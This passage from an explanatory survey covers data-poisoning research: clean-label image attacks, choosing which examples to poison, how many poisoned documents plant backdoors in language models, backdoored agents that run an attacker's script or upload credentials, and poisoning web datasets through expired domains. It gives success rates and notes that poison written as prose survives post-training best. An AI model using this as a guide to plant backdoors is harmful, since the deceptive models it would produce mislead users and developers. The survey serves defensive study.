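They started from the attack that would be easiest if labels were open to manipulation, which is to add the target image itself with the wrong label. In training, each example pushes the model's weights in some direction, given by its gradient. The mislabelled target would push them towards the attacker's goal. A clean-label attacker can't add that example, but can adjust correctly labelled images until their combined push points the same way. The attacker takes one trained surrogate, holds its weights fixed, and minimises

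1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and h is the sum of the gradients from the poisoned images. The value is 0 when the two point in exactly the same direction.

Suppose a model had only two weights and training on the mislabelled target would push them in the direction (1, 0). One poisoned image pushes them in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another in the direction (0.6, −0.8). The two pushes add up to (1.2, 0), which is the target's direction, so no single image has to reproduce the target's effect on its own. Geiping and colleagues also found that the poisoned images' features were distributed much like those of clean ones.

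The victim's weights change throughout training, but the attacker matches gradients at only one setting of the weights. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack makes progress as long as the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned and the training steps are small enough. They cannot guarantee this alignment, but they measured it during training and found it stayed positive with the poison and negative without it.

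The calculation uses only the images to be altered and a trained network, so the attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the victim's dataset. In the ImageNet experiments, the surrogate was a public network trained on ImageNet, the same collection the victim used. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of how well the attack works when the surrogate was trained on different data.

A tRaining detail the attacker doesn't know about can make poison much less effective. Many developers randomly shift, crop and flip images during training. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded every time against a victim who did not do this, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. When the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91.25%. The attacker only needed to know what kind of changes to expect, not which ones the victim would make to each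 image.

### How far the poison transfers

Poisoning is less likely to work when the victim's architecture differs from the one the attacker used to make the poison. In a common test on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They made the poison using a ResNet-18 network and trained three kinds of victim on the poisoned data. The attack succeeded in 45% of cases on newly trained ResNet-18 networks, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11.

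Using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised the rate on ResNet-18 to 55% but left it at 7% on VGG11. Using six surrogates, two each of three designs, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%. Because the mixed set included the designs that the victims used, the result shows that one poisoned dataset can work against several known candidates, but not that it would work against a design missing from the attacker's list.

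Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Cloud AutoML, using a poisoned version of ImageNet and larger changes to each image. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all of them. They used a single target, so the test gives only a rough idea of the success rate.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether earlier results depended on favourable conditions. They reproduced four attacks in settings close to those of the original papers and got success rates between 69% and 92%. Then they changed one condition at a time. With a more common training method and random crops and flips, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of a related attack, convex polytope, fell from 88% to 19%. When the victim's architecture differed from the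 surrogate's, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target picture was mirrored, a serious weakness for an attack meant to fool a camera.

Some of the original experiments had also used few trials and only one or two pairs of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Randomly chosen pairs gave very different results. Some supposedly clean-label images were not clean, including one of a cat that the changes had made unrecognisable.

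Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a standard test with random targets, the same limit of 8 on each colour value, and 100 trials for most results. In the version below, the victim starts with a network trained on other data, keeps most of it fixed, and trains a final layer on a partly poisoned dataset. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the images are poisoned, and in TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a similarly small number are. The known network is the one the attacker used to make the poison.

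| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unseen networks | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Testing an attack on a known network can be misleading. Bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space, was by far the strongest attack in such a test, but about nine in ten attempts failed on networks the attacker had not seen. When victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching had an average success rate of 26% over three architectures, while no other attack in the comparison reached 3%. The clean-label backdoor that distorts images before adding a trigger fell from 86% in its original setting to 1%. Part of that drop may be because the limit on pixel changes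 also applied to the trigger, making it much fainter.

Clean-label poison remains a real risk for victims who use popular architectures, because an attacker can easily make a good guess at the architecture. These results don't show that such poison works on models in general.

### Some targets are much harder than others

An average success rate also hides large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to attack 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks worked in all eight trials, while 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of their trials.

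To predict which pictures would be hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each one classified a picture correctly over 40 passes through the data. Pictures that the models almost always got right were the hardest to attack. For aeroplanes, attacks on the 50 most reliably classified pictures succeeded 47.28% of the time, against 93.83% for the 50 least reliable. The second figure may overstate the attack's success, because clean models already misclassify some of those pictures. In a more detailed analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and label because a clean model already gave the label the attacker wanted.

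The gap between reliable and unreliable targets grew when the attacker had less poison. For dog pictures at a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks on reliable targets succeeded 96.3% of the time and attacks on unreliable ones 98.8%. At 0.1%, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred targets can therefore pick an easy one, but an attacker who needs a particular target can't choose how difficult it is.

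The pattern held for a second architecture on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet, where some of the targets expected to be easiest were the hardest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class, which left the models poorly trained and their record of correct answers too noisy to be useful. All these attackers knew the victim's architecture, training method and clean data. Xu and colleagues chose that setting to measure the strongest threat and note that attacks using surrogates do much worse. A black-box attacker should therefore expect lower success rates than these, even on easy targets.

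### Choosing which examples to poison

Recent work on dirty-label backdoors has turned to choosing which examples should carry the trigger. The method of Yang and colleagues spreads the poison across groups of similar images. On CIFAR-10, with a patch trigger and only 20 poisoned images, it reached a success rate of 98.32%, compared with 81.22% for images chosen at random. Random choice was already enough for a strong attack, but not a dependable one, because its success rate fell to about 45% for one of the ten target labels. The selected images still reached about 89% for that label.

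With the same selected images, the attack succeeded about 98.3% of the time on ResNet-18, 97.4% on MobileNetV3, 99.2% on DenseNet-121 and 89.7% on a transformer, which is a quite different kind of network. Changing the training method reduced success more in some cases, and the lowest average was 86.3%. The attacker did not have to train a surrogate on the victim's task, and selecting the images took 21 seconds, compared with almost an hour for a method that trains a full surrogate.

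Yang and colleagues also tried spreading the poison out so that no image in the dataset is too far from a poisoned one. This rule can use some of the 20 places on unusual images, and its success rate was only about 51%, well below that of random choice.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for models that analyse computer code. For each candidate program, the attacker measures how strongly a surrogate model favours the attacker's chosen output with the trigger present, and again with it masked or replaced by something harmless. The attacker then poisons the programs for which the trigger makes the biggest difference.

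One task was to decide whether a program contains a security flaw. The trigger was an inserted line of inactive code. An unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer for 56.71% of the triggered programs, since there are only two possible answers. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, random choice raised this to 60.59% and selection to 70.68%. With 0.5% poisoned, they reached 92.91% and 97.32%, so selection matters most when the attacker can plant very little. Selection can also make results more consistent. In a code-repair task with 0.2% poisoned, random choice averaged 57.76% with a standard deviation of 30 points, and selection averaged 84.76% with a standard deviation of 11.

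Lee and colleagues then gave attacker and victim different models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. The largest drop was 3.0 percentage points, from 67.78% to 64.83%. That drop is within the variation between runs, and the lower figure is still above the 60.41% for random choice. Different training settings lowered the result by at most 3.3 points. A surrogate trained on a quarter of the victim's data did no worse on the flaw-detection task, and in one case it did clearly better, which they could not explain.

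The contrast with clean-label attacks probably comes from the surrogate's role. In gradient matching, the whole attack depends on pixel changes determined by the surrogate, so an error in the surrogate can ruin the poison. In sample selection, the attack still depends on the trigger and the wrong label, and the surrogate only ranks candidates. However, a misleading ranking can badly weaken the attack. In a task that asks whether two programs do the same thing, an older selection method had an attack success rate of 8.00% with one trigger, no better than a clean model, while random choice reached 99.55%. According to Lee and colleagues, the older method picked the pairs whose content most strongly contradicted the attacker's label.

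### What each attack needs besides write access

| Attack | Control of labels | Clean training data | Knowledge of the victim's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor, examples chosen at random | Yes | No | None |
| Dirty-label backdoor, examples selected | Yes | All or part | None, or a rough surrogate |
| Feature collision | No | No | The network that produces its features |
| MetaPoison | No | Yes | A varied set of surrogates |
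| Gradient matching | No | The images to be altered | A trained surrogate of a similar design |

Only the attack in the first row comes close to needing write access alone, and it also requires control of labels and later inputs. Selecting examples reduces the number an attacker must plant, but an attacker who can't see the clean data can usually plant more instead.

Taking control of labels away from outsiders pushes them towards attacks that need a good guess about the model, and the standard tests suggest that most attempts fail when the guess is wrong. This protection is weaker if the developer uses a popular public network, since the attacker can download the same one. It disappears if the developer takes labels from the same source as the images, as when a web page supplies both a photograph and its caption.

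## How many poisoned examples are enough

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, the attack gets harder as language models grow and train on more text. For Olmo 3, 0.1% of the pretraining data would be almost 6 billion tokens, about two and a half times the amount that came from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus doesn't make the attack harder, and it offers more places to plant them.

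The formula for a classifier that fits its data perfectly supports the second view, since clean data that never contains the trigger can't cancel its effect, however much of it there is. But a language model is usually trained on each pretraining document only once or a few times, so it might never learn a pattern that occurs in a few hundred documents out of billions, and post-training might erase the pattern if it does. Researchers have had to train models from scratch to find out.

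### Poisoning by percentage

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments that followed poison from pretraining into a finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. An attacker couldn't know how the developer would mark the turns, so the documents used the formats of five other models. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning with clean data.

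Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. One trigger made models answer with gibberish, on up to 100% of prompts. Another made them repeat their prompts, which can contain confidential instructions. The third attack had no trigger and made models favour one product over another or prefer a false statement of fact. The fourth used a trigger meant to make models comply with harmful requests. It often made the output incoherent but did not consistently increase unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. The failure is therefore weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors.

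The gibberish attack still worked after post-training when Zhang and colleagues cut the poisoning rate to 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. At 0.0001% it had no clear effect. But every model had trained on the same amount of text, so the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned documents always changed together, and the experiments couldn't show which one determined whether the attack worked.

### The same documents in more text

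Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

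Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 100, the average token has a probability of about 1%. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

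With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoning rate

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share was 0.0035%. The share differed by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked about equally well. It also began to work at a similar stage of training, once the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. The number of poisoned tokens needed fits the earlier figures reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack needed somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million, and this one needed between 168,000 and 420,000.

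Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

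How Souly and colleagues grouped the poisoned examples made some difference. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and when they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor. In a further test, four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough for a high success rate, whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Those four batches held about 4,000 examples, however, many more than 250.

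### Smaller numbers in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights they could not see. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

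The person running the training chooses the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In this experiment, it had a much larger effect than a hundredfold increase in clean data. When Souly and colleagues lowered the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90.

They also searched for simple equations that fit the results. For Llama, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned, the success rate was approximately

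0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

To keep the success rate constant as n grows, 0.86^β × log n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies log n by 5/3, and about three more poisoned examples make up for that. The number needed is called "near-constant" because it grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The equation for the Pythia experiments did not contain n at all. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit equally well, so the two equations summarize the tested range and may not hold outside it.

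The constant varies a good deal between tasks. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests had a success rate above 90% with about 90 poisoned examples among 24,500. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) concerns adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train and add to an existing model. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor had a detectable effect. With 19 it worked about half the time, and with 23 (4.2% of a small training set) it worked more than 90% of the time.

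At the other extreme, the backdoor in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) needed about a thousand poisoned examples. It makes an agent (a model that operates other software) upload the user's credentials while carrying out an ordinary request, once the date reaches a chosen year. The attacker publishes the model and controls all of its training, so this isn't a black-box attack, but the experiment measured the effect of the number of poisoned examples separately from that of their share of the data. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near that threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

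Clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. But Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of clean examples only fourfold, so their runs test dilution less strongly than the fine-tuning experiments above.

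### What clean training removes

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining is of little use to an attacker if the developer's later training removes it. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their German-switching Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded. Three ways of mixing in the poison had all produced backdoors with almost perfect success, but these faded at different speeds, and the team could not explain the differences. In one test, clean training helped the attacker. The poisoned model soon stopped reacting to some phrases that merely resembled the trigger but still reacted to the trigger itself, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

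Fine-tuning removed backdoors more thoroughly. When all the poison came at the start, another 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The team also simulated safety training with German questions answered in English, the reverse of the backdoor behavior. A hundred such examples brought the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and a larger set brought it close to zero on Pythia.

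That second test favoured the defender, because the training examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write such examples. Ordinary safety training is more likely to remove backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, since it already covers such requests. This may be another reason why Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack failed. However, the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors its researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived safety training, especially in larger models.

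*Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning. Preference tuning weakened the attack on a model with 3 billion parameters but left the success rate above 50%, and it also lowered the model's scores on ordinary tests. Souly and colleagues did not test full, realistic post-training, and they name this as an open question.

### A planted command in a finished agent

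A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addressed that question. The attacker in these experiments can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the post-training method or the format of the model's conversations. The experiments start with the documents already in the corpus, and getting them there is a separate obstacle.

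The researchers pretrained three sizes of Qwen3 model on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that type commands into a terminal. Post-training used only clean data, with supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference tuning on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command gives them lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

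The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, any file path containing a certain company's name, which someone at that company would supply just by asking for help with their own files. The researchers also compared poisoned documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations with ones that stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command.

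The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger and style of poison | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, rule stated in prose | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, rule stated in prose | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
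| Ordinary text, behaviour demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, behaviour demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Post-training did not remove the strongest backdoor. For the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had averaged 30.2% before post-training, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format. Clean fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent, which also made the planted behaviour usable. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean models.

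Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who will get many chances. The success rates for a single try are much lower, at 50.9% for the ordinary-text trigger and 1.8% for the rare string. In one run with the rare string, a single try succeeded 3.96% of the time, and at least one of 32 tries succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. If every prompt had the same chance and the tries were independent, that second figure would have been 1 − 0.9604³² ≈ 73%. The agent must therefore have produced the command repeatedly on some prompts and rarely or never on the rest.

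The two triggers also came with different tasks, which makes the gap between them hard to interpret. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, sometimes with a remote script, so downloading and running a script was already close to what the user wanted. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the poison caused it. But the researchers did not test the poisoned models on set-up requests with another company's path, so part of the 92.7% may come from the kind of request rather than the company's name.

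### Far fewer documents

A rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, which is a lot to plant, so the researchers tried smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string and the prose style. With 50,000 documents, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, it did so on 1.4%. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance.

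The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in the gibberish experiment. Similar amounts of poison produced gibberish reliably but the malicious command only rarely, although the gibberish was tested before post-training and the command after it.

The researchers also tried 250 documents, and the attack failed with every combination of model and trigger they tested, including the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger. This doesn't exactly repeat the gibberish experiment, because the documents were short and 250 of them came to only about 50,000 tokens. But it does show that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor.

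Other single runs kept the number of poisoned documents at 50,000 and gave larger models more clean text, much as Souly and colleagues had done. If that number decided the outcome, the results should have been similar. With the rare string, the rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle model's rate was also higher than in any of its three runs with ten times as many poisoned documents. The results varied too much between runs to confirm or rule out that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for this backdoor.

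### Why a stated rule beat a demonstration

The prose documents worked better than demonstrations almost everywhere, by 92.7% to 3.2% in the clearest case, even though demonstrations look more like the situation in which the agent will later act. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns different things from the two styles. It learns how to reply in a conversation from sample conversations, but clean post-training overwrites that habit because it consists largely of conversations with better replies. It learns an association between the trigger and the command from a document that describes a rule, much as it learns facts about software from other documents. Clean post-training contains nothing that contradicts the rule, and the agent can draw on the rule in a format that the attacker never saw.

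The idea fits earlier work in which training on documents that only state something led models to act as if it were true. It also fits another of the team's tests, in which, after fine-tuning, the ordinary-text trigger worked about as well on new file paths (92.0%) as on those in the poisoned data (92.2%). The model had evidently learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

However, the prose documents came in 50 styles, such as forum answers and manuals, and the demonstrations in only 20, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using prose rather than demonstrations. Demonstrations can also succeed. Zhang and colleagues used them for their gibberish attack, which survived post-training almost perfectly. Post-training may have had less to overwrite in that case, because producing gibberish requires no particular content and ordinary conversations never include the trigger.

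The result is bad for defenders in either case. They can fairly easily filter sample conversations out of web text by their format, but a false sentence in a software manual looks like any other sentence.

### Larger models that kept less

In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite after post-training. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and added text without a trigger that favoured one company or product over a competitor. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped.

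At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, pretrained models of every size moved 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points towards the attacker's choice. After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its shift, or about 40%. The two largest kept 0.9 and 2.6 points, less than 15% of their shifts. Shifts that small, measured on 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of names, are hard to distinguish from no effect.

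Because Graf and colleagues fixed the rate, their larger models received more poison. At 0.001%, the smallest model saw about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest about 520,000. This makes it possible to compare models that saw roughly similar amounts of poison in very different amounts of clean text:

- The smallest model moved 9.5 points with 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest moved 11.2 points with 520,000.
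- With ten times as much poison each, they moved 18.6 and 18.7 points.

The largest model had 20 times as much clean text but needed at most about twice as much poison for a similar effect. Before post-training, a planted preference seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share, as the gibberish backdoor does. The disagreement is about what happens after post-training. The larger models kept less of the preference, and a shortage of poison can't explain this because they were trained on much more of it in total.

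The type of planted behaviour probably matters. A backdoor stays inactive during clean post-training because its trigger never appears, so the training seldom changes it. A general preference is active whenever the model compares products or brands, and training on ordinary conversations may push it back towards neutral. If larger models learn more from the same instruction tuning, they would also lose more of the preference. That would explain both trends, but no experiment has tested a preference and a backdoor on the same models with the same post-training.

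Several other differences could contribute. The agent experiments used the same text and poison for every model size, so the smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25. The two teams' model sizes barely overlap. Their measures also differ, since one study counts a backdoor that works once in 32 tries as a full success, while the other averages small changes in probability. Zhang and colleagues, whose models ranged up to 7 billion parameters, found no clear effect of size except in the attack that made models repeat their prompts. They also found that planted preferences did survive post-training, at the same 0.1% rate.

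Diffuse effects of pretraining can last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's own behaviour. It is not about an attack, but in its experiments the effects persisted through post-training and further harmless fine-tuning. So a planted tendency won't necessarily fade just because it has no trigger, and its strength and subject must matter too.

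### What theory predicts

A theory of poisoning could help show which of these results should hold for larger models. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, offer one, but for a different quantity. They study how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoning rate ε rises. In their own training runs, the damage grew roughly as ε^a, where a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. If training responded smoothly to a small amount of poison, the damage would instead grow as ε², so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage.

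To explain this, they analyse a simplified model that learns P separate quantities from D examples, each of which carries information about only one of them. Some clean examples are extreme, and a number q describes how rare these are. The learner caps the influence of extreme examples. A high cap preserves more information from rare clean examples but also lets the poison do more harm. With the best choice of cap, the damage grows as

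ε^(q/(q+2)) when clean examples are scarce, and ε^(2−2/q) when they are plentiful.

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so reducing the poisoning rate a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

Suppose 1% of the examples are poisoned. With a thousand examples for each quantity, about ten are poisoned and 990 are clean, so the clean ones dilute the poison everywhere. With only about one example for each quantity, most quantities receive no poison, but where a poisoned example does land, little or nothing outweighs it. A trigger resembles the second case because clean text contains few or no examples of it. This is only an analogy. Halder and colleagues do not model triggers, and their theory doesn't predict how many documents a backdoor needs or whether it will survive post-training. They also consider the link between their simplified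 model and real language models unproven.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a backdoor in a single artificial neuron. They calculate how strong the trigger must be when the attacker poisons a share π of one class of examples. Strength means how far the trigger shifts an input, which for an image roughly corresponds to how visible the trigger is. If the neuron can use only fixed features of the data, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4). When the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. In experiments on small sets of images, networks that learn features were also easier to backdoor.

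Modern networks do learn features, so this helps explain why small shares of poison can be so effective. But it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant. If the clean data grow 20-fold and the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the theory still requires a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues' trigger stayed the same. One possible reason is that larger language models learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution, whereas Seddik and Seddik kept their model the same size. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of text for models of a fixed size, with little effect.

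### How far the number carries over

The evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant is strongest for simple backdoors with a rare trigger, measured soon after the model has learned them. For these backdoors, the number stayed nearly constant across large changes in the amount of clean data, for two planted behaviours in pretraining and several in fine-tuning. The largest of these pretraining experiments used 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's corpus is about 23 times larger. That is a long extrapolation, but the experiments already covered a range at least as wide. If the number holds at that scale, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000007% of the corpus, and a developer could not assume that such a small percentage was safe.

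The figure of 250 documents generalises much less well. The number needed ranged from 23 examples in a small adapter to about a thousand for the credential-stealing agent, and it changed with the learning rate and with how the poisoned examples were distributed across batches. The backdoor that ran a downloaded script succeeded only occasionally after post-training, even with ten times as many documents. An estimate of the number needed for a new attack therefore has to start from an experiment with the same behaviour, similar documents and a similar sequence of later training. Nobody has published such an experiment for a malicious command in a model as large as those companies now deploy.

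## How outside text gets into a training corpus

An attacker who wants to poison a training corpus first has to get text into it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most earlier work on poisoning assumed this was possible. They found two ways to do it with little money and no inside knowledge. An attacker can buy domains that a published dataset still links to, or edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy of its articles.

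### Buying a dataset's expired links

Large image collections often come as lists of web addresses with captions. The five billion images listed in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing them could also raise privacy and copyright problems. Users therefore download the images themselves, sometimes years after the maintainer made the list. If a domain on the list has expired in the meantime, someone can buy it and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and later users see different content at the same address.

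A 2022 check of ten datasets found that the share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in one of the newest datasets to 6.48% in a collection of faces from 2010. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images. The prices and the available domains will have changed since then. COYO-700M was already exposed on the day it came out in August 2022. Collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired in that time, so an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

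The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out how many did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests they received. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to the researchers' domains. More than 800 downloads met this strict test. The researchers answered every request with an error message, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

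A domain's buyer can't change the captions but can put any picture at an address that already has a useful one, because usually nobody checks the pictures against the captions again. For example, Carlini and colleagues wanted a model to mistake an unrelated picture for an apple. They found 1,000 images with captions that mentioned apples, all on domains that were for sale, and replaced them with the unrelated picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. They did the same with nine other pictures and labels, then used the altered copy to train a model that matches images with text. The attack worked for six of the ten pictures, although each replaced only 0.00025% of the dataset. A similar test made an image generator's safety filter flag nine out of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

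To check whether anyone had already used this attack, the researchers also searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found no sign of the attack in LAION-400M.

Cryptographic hashes can prevent split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a different code. The maintainer publishes the hash of each image as it was first collected, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match its published hash. This doesn't help if the image was already poisoned when the maintainer collected it.

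Checking hashes also excludes a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals from 2018. Requiring an exact match would therefore have discarded 62% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to get past it.

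Before the study by Carlini and colleagues, only two of the ten datasets came with image hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two ignored them. The researchers contacted the maintainers, who then added hashes to six datasets. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for the program that had made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. However, the maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional, and three large datasets released after the study's first version had none.

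Reviewers of the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the previous decade had lacked these checks. They acknowledged that maintainers had a reason to omit them, because many users care more about a model's accuracy than its security.

### Editing an encyclopedia before its snapshot

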